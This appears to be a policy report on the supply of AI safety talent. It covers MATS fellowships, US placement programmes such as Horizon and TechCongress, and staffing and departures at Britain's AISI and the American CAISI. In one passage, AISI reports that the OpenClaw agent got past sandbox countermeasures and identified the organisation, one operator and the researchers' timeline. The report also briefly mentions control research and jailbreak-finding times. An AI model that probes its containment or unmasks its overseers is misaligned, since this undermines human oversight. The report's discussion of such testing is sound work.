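At the start of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows what they would probably have done that winter without it. About 24 percent expected to do independent alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) without a mentor, and 13 percent expected to do it with one, so as many as 37 percent expected to do safety research anyway. Another 21 percent expected to work at a technology company outside the field. These were guesses about a single winter, though. Fellows who would have worked at a technology company might have joined the field a year later, and those who would have done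 research alone might have given up.

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, also relies on what participants believe. He says fellows who had already done safety research generally thought the programme much better than their alternatives, or critical for finding collaborators. He thinks the right comparison is with a junior researcher who applies for a grant, moves to a research hub and hopes a mentor answers her emails. That fairly describes one alternative, but many fellows had others, including jobs at technology companies. Kidd says an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one.

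MATS already has the data for a much better test. In summer 2026 it made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Because applications are poor predictors of performance, the lowest-ranked people who got a place and the highest-ranked people who didn't are probably very similar. Comparing their careers after two or three years would be fairly close to an experiment. The comparison would still understate the value of fellowships in general if many of those who missed out joined another programme. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

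### Why a shortage of senior researchers limits junior posts

The managers whom MATS Research interviewed described plenty of promising juniors but too few people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few newcomers before the quality of her supervision falls, so an organisation may have money for new posts and still leave them unfilled. When it does hire, it looks for people who can choose their own projects and contribute at once, which in practice means people who have already done a similar job. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get permission for more posts.

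Fellowships draw on the same senior people. In winter 2023–24, 95 percent of MATS mentors said that taking one more fellow would slow their own projects. For summer 2026 MATS planned about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, which suggests that each mentor can spare little time. Research managers take over some of the work and don't have to be outstanding researchers, but they are also hard to find. In the 2023–24 programme the median mentor thought research managers had saved about four productive hours.

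Automation could make this shortage worse. Junior researchers have traditionally run experiments and written code in return for supervision. As AI agents take over those tasks, senior researchers get less help from the people they teach and must also spend time checking the agents' work. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for such work within two to five years. They expected more demand for people who can choose good questions and judge results.

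But people usually develop that judgement by doing the junior work. An organisation that stops hiring juniors saves money and attention now but leaves the field with fewer supervisors a few years later. Each employer also has an incentive to let others do the training, since a trained researcher can leave for a better offer. AI tools might shorten the apprenticeship by letting a newcomer attempt more projects and see more of them fail, but there is little published evidence of this so far.

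### How fast a national team could grow

This example uses invented numbers to show how much supervision matters. A government starts with six people who can supervise. Each takes on a fixed number of juniors, who take up all her time until they can supervise others. The team then takes on its next group. It has enough money but hires no more experienced people. Just before each new group arrives, the same share of the original and newly trained supervisors leaves.

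| Juniors per supervisor | Years until a junior can supervise | Share who leave before each new intake | Team at the start | After three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | None | 18 | 54 | 162 |
| 2 | 3 | One third | 18 | 36 | 72 |
| 2 | 6 | None | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| 1 | 3 | None | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 3 | Half | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If each supervisor takes *j* juniors and a share *d* of the team leaves before the next intake, each three-year round of training multiplies the team's size by (1 + *j*)(1 − *d*). With two juniors per supervisor and no departures, the team triples each round. If a third of the staff leave each round, it only doubles, and after six years it is less than half the size it would have been with no departures. With one junior per supervisor and half the staff leaving each round, the team stays the same size.

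Hiring another six experienced people at the start would double every figure in the table. The team that loses a third of its staff would otherwise need three years of growth to get the same increase. This is a good reason to recruit a few senior people who are willing to teach from companies or non-profits, even if the government intends to train everyone else.

Even the fastest-growing team would need only 12 juniors at the start, 36 after three years and 108 after six. If the estimate for 2026 is roughly right, fellowships produce many times that number every year. Citizenship and clearance rules would exclude many fellows, especially in a small country, but any government is likely to run short of supervisors before applicants.

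Real teams wouldn't grow this neatly. Some juniors would learn to supervise in a year and others never would, and the supervisors would also have to test models. A team that had to examine a new model every few weeks might have no time to teach.

### Who benefits from the graduates

Governments hire from fellowships. Pivotal lists AISI among the places where its 129 alumni have gone to work. Clay found that most alumni in the field work for non-profits, which suggests that fellowships don't mainly supply AI companies. Governments also benefit when graduates join or found third-party evaluators. But no programme appears to publish how many of its alumni work in government, and the total could be small.

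AI companies have several advantages over governments in recruiting fellows. Many mentors at MATS work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and get to know the fellows before any ministry does. The companies can also offer higher pay and don't need to wait for a security clearance. MATS accepts people of any nationality and helps them with American visas, which is good for research but means that some graduates can't take a sensitive post in the country where they trained.

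Fellowships therefore do most to ease the shortage of junior researchers, which was never the most severe shortage. MATS has moved to three programmes a year, but the extra graduates will help governments only if there are people to supervise them. Governments might achieve more by funding extensions inside their own teams, or senior staff whose job includes teaching, than by funding more entry-level places.

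AISI already mentors fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists it among the groups that would take on fellows that summer, alongside Anthropic and Redwood Research. AISI can watch a candidate work for three months before offering her a job, and employers say they trust this kind of evidence most. Mentoring takes hours that its senior researchers could spend on testing, and a fellow who does well may still accept an offer from a company.

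## Whether placements bring expertise into government

A research fellowship trains someone whom a government might later hire, while a placement puts a specialist to work in government straight away.

Remco Zwetsloot saw the need for placements in 2019, when he was recruiting for a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls candidates who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. He often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks. Horizon pays the fellows, so an office can try one out for a year at little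 risk.

### How a placement works

According to Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, the fellows train part time, mostly online, in how the federal government works and in skills such as memo writing. In April and May, they approach possible hosts with Horizon's help, and the hosts decide whom to take. Nearly all fellows find a host, and most get more than one offer.

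Base salaries are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Horizon has just added the senior level. Fellows and senior fellows serve for 12 months and may get a second term. Junior fellows serve for six months and can go only to think tanks. The host supervises and directs all the work, and Zwetsloot says the fellow and the host choose the subject.

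TechCongress, a non-profit, places technologists in congressional offices. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, fellows advise on policy rather than build software, and they accompany members of Congress to committee hearings and floor votes. Fellows must be US citizens or qualify for DACA, a programme for people who came to the country as children.

Under ethics rules, a fellow should not replace a full-time employee. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* explains that this is why it doesn't place fellows in the same office two years in a row. The policy prevents offices from using free fellows to avoid hiring staff. But an office that comes to rely on a fellow will lose her after a year unless it can offer her a job.

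### Four American programmes and a British one

The table compares four American programmes. The Horizon figures come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate* job advert, the TechCongress figures from Roll Call, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) figures from *AAAS STPF*, a short description of its fellowships. The planned size of the US Tech Force comes from an interview with Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), on OPM's website.

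| Programme | Where people work | Number of people | Usual term | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | More than 80 since 2022, and 35 more in 2026 | 12 months, with a possible second term | Horizon, from donations |
| TechCongress | Congress | 140 in about ten years | One year | TechCongress |
| AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowships | All branches of the federal government | Seven in 1973, now more than 250 a year | One year for the AI fellows in the Senate | Varies; technology companies have supported some posts |
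| US Tech Force | Federal agencies | About 1,000 planned | Two years | The government |

The Tech Force is the newest of the four and would be by far the largest. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* compares it with two earlier schemes. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort. The Tech Force was due to start with a pilot group in spring 2026 and its first regular cohort by September.

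Private companies have a larger role in the Tech Force than in the other programmes. It had 37 company partners by June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. FedScoop lists OpenAI, xAI, Google Public Sector and Palantir among them. OPM says the companies provide training, nominate employees for temporary government service and help create paths into the private sector for participants.

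The Tech Force helps people move to companies at the end of a term, while Horizon looks for people who will stay in public service. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that paying fellows too much would attract people who wouldn't accept a government salary afterwards. At the time, most Horizon fellows earned $105,000, about a fifth less than the 2027 rate.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs fellowships that encourage people in industry to spend a year on secondment in the public sector, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Secondees arrive with recent knowledge of their companies and expect to go back, so they have much the same divided loyalties as the managers companies lend to the Tech Force. Transformer doesn't report how many people have taken part or whether any came from a frontier developer.

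### Where fellows go afterwards

Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government. But this figure doesn't separate government jobs from other policy jobs, which can include work at think tanks and advocacy groups. Some alumni also spent their fellowships at think tanks and may never have worked in government.

*Horizon Institute for Public Service* is an outside assessment by Founders Pledge, but not a disinterested one, because Founders Pledge advises donors and recommends Horizon to them. It interviewed several current and former fellows, and others who work in American policy. All the fellows interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and that they planned to stay. At the time, everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service, but Founders Pledge thought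 it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

That caution seems right, because current fellows have good reason to speak well of the organisation that pays them. As with technical fellowships, we would learn more by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

The AAAS programme is better suited to studying long-term effects, because some of its first fellows have had time to finish their careers. An alumni survey would still need a comparison group.

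Much less is known about the field as a whole. The estimate of 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covers only programmes linked to the community concerned about existential risk from AI. It would leave out general science programmes such as AAAS, which alone places more than 250 people a year. The author's figure of several hundred graduates a year is a guess. She adds that at least a few of the fellowships had empty places, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

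Nobody seems to have published what share of these graduates enter government, how long they stay, or how many can do technical work. Some may already have been officials, in which case a fellowship might have improved their knowledge without adding anyone to the workforce.

### What fellows have changed

The clearest achievement that Zwetsloot described in 2023 was a Horizon fellow's work helping to run the health department's programme of free home Covid tests and masks, which was unrelated to AI. The fellow worked in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. Zwetsloot expected many of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", such as having enough people who can answer policymakers' questions about technology.

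The best-documented AI work concerns export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. Horizon has published profiles of two fellows who worked on these controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One supported the House Foreign Affairs Committee's work on them. The other, a data scientist, joined the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, and studied whether they could reduce the danger of combining AI with biology. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles describe the fellows' work but don't establish whether it changed any decisions.

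The Washington Examiner also points to the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the bill in August 2025, and legislators later added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act. While hosting the fellow, the office had also drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. The fellow may well have worked on both the act and the letters, but a senator with those concerns could have introduced the same bill without a fellow's help.

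None of these examples involves testing a frontier model. Fellows' influence on legislation is also hard to trace, because a bill lists its sponsors but not the staff who drafted it.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's money

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington (summarised for Fortune in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's main allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for House and Senate committees and in the departments of defence, state and homeland security.

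Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. They also pointed to the foundation's ties to those companies, including a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017.

The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* quotes a more specific argument from the AI researcher Deborah Raji. She contended that Open Philanthropy wanted an AI licensing system that only some companies could satisfy, and that this would entrench the leading ones. The New American is a partisan conservative magazine, but it also carries a reply from Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine, who said the foundation was separate from Horizon and rejected the claim that it had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

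Open Philanthropy and Horizon were closer at the start. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, since Horizon was not yet its own legal entity. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently even then. He says Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. He also says that people who have worked at AI companies don't necessarily support them, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there.

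These replies address whether the funder gives orders, and the critics' published case doesn't show that it did. But a foundation can influence policy without giving orders, by choosing which kinds of expert an office can have for free. An office with a free specialist in catastrophic AI risk and nobody who knows about discrimination by hiring software will probably do more about catastrophic risk. Horizon offers at least some range of expertise, since one of its early fellows worked on auditing AI tools for equity. Offices can also turn down a fellow whose views they dislike.

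The dispute returned in 2025, when the Washington Examiner linked Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into work on AI risk. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for the AI industry to insert "its staffers into Congress". Horizon replied that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization", and that fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. The newspaper counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones.

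Stretton's description doesn't fit the newspaper's examples well. In 2023 critics thought the fellows would serve the interests of AI companies, but export controls reduced Nvidia's sales. A funder with strong views on AI sometimes wants what the companies want and sometimes the opposite. Its influence is a fair concern in both cases because, like the companies, it is unelected.

Lazzaro wrote that the foundation was wielding influence covertly. Horizon now publishes its fellows' placements, but its donors are harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists 2024 grants of about $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both are donor-advised funds, charities that hold money for donors and pass it on at their request. The list doesn't name those donors, and an office can't judge a funder's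 interest in a bill without knowing who the funder is.

The law permitting these arrangements does not seem to have changed. Lazzaro attributed them to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and the Washington Examiner cited the same act two years later. The clearest change since then is the Justice Department's opinion on Tech Force recruits' shares, which loosened the rules on company ties.

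### When AI companies pay for the experts or lend them

AI companies have also helped to pay for fellows. In September 2023, Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* reported that AAAS had placed six scientists in Senate offices for a year to advise on AI. They came from universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. That December, Politico reported that technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, were supporting AAAS and so indirectly paying the salaries of researchers involved in regulating AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*.

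Heinrich and Rounds, two of the senators most involved in AI legislation, got free advice from the fellows they hosted. Some of these fellows were paid for by Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI, and others came from an AAAS programme that AI companies supported.

Any objection to Open Philanthropy's role applies more strongly to the companies' role, because a company has a direct financial interest in the rules it will have to follow. Sending the money through an old scientific society probably gives a company less influence over any one fellow, but also makes the payment harder to notice.

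The Tech Force avoids part of this problem because the government pays the salaries. But the companies nominate some of the staff and may employ others afterwards, so both groups have a reason not to offend the companies. This may do little harm while the staff are replacing an agency's old software, but it would matter a great deal if a testing centre such as CAISSI recruited on the same terms. Scale AI, which became a partner in June 2026, sells AI testing and had an agreement to develop tests with CAISSI's predecessor. It now also helps train government technologists and can nominate its own employees.

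Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. He also asked why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower when it "can just hire it itself".

### How much frontier experience fellows bring

Few fellows seem to have frontier experience. Horizon accepts expertise gained through coursework, research projects or deep self-study, and its fellows have included historians, lawyers and doctors. Moore (2021) says in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* that TechCongress places "computer scientists, engineers, and other technologists". The Tech Force mainly recruits people early in their careers, and Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*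 (2025) describes even the managers on loan from companies as early-career.

There are exceptions, such as the fellow who went from OpenAI to Blumenthal's office. But jobs at AI developers vary widely. Zwetsloot, for example, spent a few months at OpenAI as a contractor after a doctorate in political science. No programme seems to publish how many of its fellows have trained, tested or safeguarded a leading model.

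A lack of frontier experience doesn't matter much for most work in Congress. According to Transformer, a legislator's staff need enough technical knowledge to ask good questions, spot doubtful answers and notice the politics behind advice that sounds neutral. Without such people, offices depend on company briefings. A fellow with sound general knowledge of machine learning can help a great deal without having run a large training project. A team that tests frontier models needs more expertise than this, and placements have so far done little to supply it.

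Horizon may be able to attract more experienced people now. Its senior fellows typically have at least 12 years' experience and are paid at least $190,000, which is more than an agency could pay an outside consultant in 2025. According to the call that Binghamton University published, Horizon also runs the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster route into the executive branch for people who already have government or policy experience. These salaries are still far below those of senior researchers at frontier developers, so the programmes will probably attract people who already want to leave industry.

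Another option is to teach people who already work in government. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. These staff know how a bill passes and have jobs to return to. But the foundation also takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, so this approach does not avoid the industry's influence either.

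Congress once had its own permanent technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports. Transformer reports that it cost $22 million a year when it closed, and that Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has had a science and technology team since 2019. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, but Kosar doesn't consider it a full replacement.

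The founders of both Horizon and TechCongress also want permanent expertise. Zwetsloot says fellowships are too small to meet the need and are not a long-term solution by themselves. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, told Roll Call that the expertise "needs to live in-house". Placements can give offices a low-risk way to find experts, but the offices need permanent jobs to offer them when the placement year ends.

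## How Britain and the United States recruit and lose specialists

Britain and the United States each set up a national institute in 2023 to test frontier models. These institutes are the obvious employers for specialists who want permanent government jobs doing that work. Britain's now has more than 100 technical staff, while the American one is still very small and lost two directors in 2026.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
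|---|---|---|
| Founding | 2023, as the Frontier AI Taskforce | Announced in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute |
| Annual budget | About £66 million (roughly $88 million), before a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, around 250 in all | About 20 in late 2025 |
| Frontier experience | No published share; recent leaders came from OpenAI and DeepMind | No published share; an early leader came from OpenAI and one director from Anthropic |
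| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical staff | Within federal pay limits |
| Nationality | Almost any for technical posts | Normally US citizens |
| Leadership, November 2026 | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | An acting director, who also runs the parent institute |
| Senior departures in 2026 | Chief scientist; the chief technology officer moved to a part-time role | Two directors |
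| Published work | Test results, research and a trends report | Reports on models until about the summer of 2026, then none |

### How AISI hires and pays

AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished in May 2026, Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

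The taskforce had to recruit almost all its specialists from outside government. Ordinary civil service terms would have ruled out many of the people it wanted, because some were foreign and many could earn far more elsewhere. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can now hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, according to its *Careers* page. AISI also sets technical pay outside the framework that normally covers digital and data specialists in government.

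These exemptions cover only particular rules. Civil Service Commission rules still require AISI to list every selection criterion in its adverts, and recruits must still pass a criminal record check and basic security screening.

Each technical salary consists of a base salary and a technical allowance. The table uses the figures in the AI Security Institute's *Sub Team Lead* advert. The last column shows the employer's pension contribution, calculated at the advertised rate of 28.97 percent of base salary.

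| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | About £10,800 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 | About £12,800 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 | About £16,800 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 | About £20,700 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | About £20,700 |

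The allowance makes up roughly half of the total at every level. Staff receive it in their normal pay and can spend it as they like, but it doesn't count towards their pensions. If it did, the government would contribute about £42,000 a year to the pension of someone at level 7, twice what it pays now. The allowance presumably also lets AISI pay more without changing the pay of other civil servants at the same grade.

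AISI's top salary below senior leadership is about $195,000, which is still low for the field. Anthropic pays its fellows at about the same rate, so AISI can't outbid a developer even for a newcomer.

AISI's openness to foreigners also has limits. Some posts don't require security vetting, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco can start testing models straight away, but may have to wait ten years to see the most secret intelligence about who might misuse them.

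The advert is for someone to lead research on control, meaning measures that detect or limit harm from a model that may not behave as intended. The team works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI asks for hands-on research with language models, papers at leading conferences and clean research code, and would also like experience of building complex products. It doesn't ask for experience at a frontier developer. This shows that AISI considers people from universities and non-profits capable of leading the work, though one advert can't show whom it appoints.

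AISI also has more secure funding than most such bodies. According to an opinion column in Mint, the government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough to last more than three and a half years at its current rate of spending. The AI Security Institute's *About* page also lists priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million for outside researchers.

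In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP doesn't say how many years the money covers. The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. The lab may compete with AISI for some biologists.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

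In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI published its findings on the model six days later, and security experts cited them widely.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model continued the earlier improvement in capture-the-flag challenges, where a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The improvement was larger in simulated attacks with many steps. One AISI simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly.

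According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, Mythos did better when AISI gave it more computing power, so AISI expected further gains. AISI stressed that it ran the tests under controlled conditions, told the model explicitly what to do and gave it access to the system. A criminal attacking a well-defended company would have to get that access first.

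The findings soon reached two ministers, who wrote an open letter urging company boards to take cyber security seriously. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* describes the letter and AISI's findings that Mythos was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model AISI had tested before, and that capabilities were doubling every four months. In December 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of about eight months for some cyber tasks.

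This is good evidence that AISI's staff can produce a useful test result quickly, but it doesn't measure how fast they test. AISI normally receives models before their release, so its testers may have had Mythos for some time before Anthropic announced it. They also had simulations ready, which a newly formed team would not have. Because AISI doesn't publish who did the work, it is unclear from the result whether former developer staff made a difference.

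Cyber attacks are also easier to score than most dangers, since a model either gets into the system or fails. AISI's other published work shows a wider range of skills. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises AISI's first report on trends, which drew on two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry. AISI's red team once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with a later generation of models, roughly 40 times as long.

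AISI has also published a case in which its own precautions failed. In April 2026 its researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off part of their research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent named the organisation, identified one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the researchers' work. Other testing institutes could learn from this, but staff who fear embarrassing their ministers would be unlikely to publish it.

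### Departures and stress at AISI

AISI's leadership has changed since June 2026. Geoffrey Irving had left by July, when PoliticsHome said he had been chief scientist "until recently". Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer and as the Prime Minister's full-time adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to her personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time post at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

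Within a few months, the two best-known AISI leaders who had come from frontier developers left their full-time roles. Neither went back to a developer. Irving co-founded a non-profit, and Leung can still give AISI valuable advice but will no longer run its technical work from day to day.

AISI also has problems below its top leadership. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of a September 2026 Financial Times article, reports that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave with stress. It attributes low morale and burnout there to a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and to staff's fears about how fast the models were improving. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of the same article, adds that those on leave were receiving psychological help and that four other people had described the effect of the testing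 deadlines.

The article also covered resignations, but neither summary clearly ties them to AISI. Kommersant refers to researchers in general, while Babel mentions leading researchers in a passage about the companies. A former AISI employee told the Financial Times that people who believe they are working on the world's most important problem can end up in a very stressful and sometimes toxic workplace. If so, the sense of mission that brings people to AISI for modest pay may later drive some of them away. Developers also set much of the pace, because testers who want to finish before a release have to work to the company's dates.

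Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI early access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Three weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic released more models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep them from AISI until American authorities had tested the models. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

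AISI did get to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and by October it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was confident this would continue, but added that a country using someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

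Losing early access to frontier models would harm AISI's recruitment as well as its testing. AISI lists this access among the benefits of working there, and without it researchers would have one less reason to turn down a company that would show them its own models.

At the end of November, AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham repeated their main conclusion to a parliamentary committee.

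One of AISI's best arguments to a candidate is probably that a head of government may repeat their findings in public within days, which few other testers can expect. This attention also brings more work. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The staff who were struggling to meet test deadlines in September will have to do some of this work too, at least until AISI hires more people with its new money.

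### The American centre loses its directors

The US AI Safety Institute also began by recruiting people with frontier experience. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and then founded the non-profit that METR grew out of.

The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Early that year, its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dismissed some employees who were still on probation. The number the institute itself lost does not appear to be public. New organisations are especially vulnerable to such cuts because many of their specialists have only recently joined.

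In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He said the centre would evaluate commercial AI systems and help American innovation while keeping the systems secure. The centre would therefore still test models, but the government no longer described the centre's purpose as safety.

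In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns to run CAISI and removed him four days later. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that he lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Two months earlier the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News.

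The centre could have kept Burns as director and excluded him from decisions about Anthropic. Some caution was reasonable, since he used to work for the company and the government is fighting it, but his earlier job was presumably easy to find out about before his appointment. Recusal would have limited what he could do, but removing him deprived the centre of all his knowledge.

In replacing Burns with Chris Fall, the administration chose knowledge of government over frontier experience. The Commerce Department said Fall "brings the scientific leadership needed" to evaluate frontier models and develop technical standards. He has a doctorate in neuroscience, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked for more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, but his published career history includes no job at a frontier developer.

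Fall soon had to deal with Anthropic anyway. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. Politico reported at the time that Fall was behind talks with senior Anthropic executives on how to restore access. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying the company had addressed the government's concerns.

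In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies. NDTV notes that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, although the centre's job includes assessing cyber security risks. Fall resigned later that month, after three months as director. Neither he nor the administration appears to have given a reason, so any link between CAISI's omission and his resignation is a guess.

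Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of CAISI while remaining director of NIST. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent CAISI director within weeks. The post was still empty in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The centre had also stopped publishing. Earlier in 2026 it had released technical assessments of open-weight Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though it revealed little about its methods. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had suddenly stopped. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

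The White House had reportedly asked staff at the centre (now CAISSI) to report to it informally. It did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, saying instead that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that such appointments present model safety as a matter of national security that calls for secrecy. If he is right, the centre may still be testing models but sending its results only to officials. That could be sensible for some findings about weapons, but it would prevent job candidates from judging the team's work.

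Candidates may also wonder what the centre is for. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if the government also encourages the largest companies to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders. A researcher who could join METR's team inside Anthropic would want to know what she could do at CAISSI that she couldn't do with METR.

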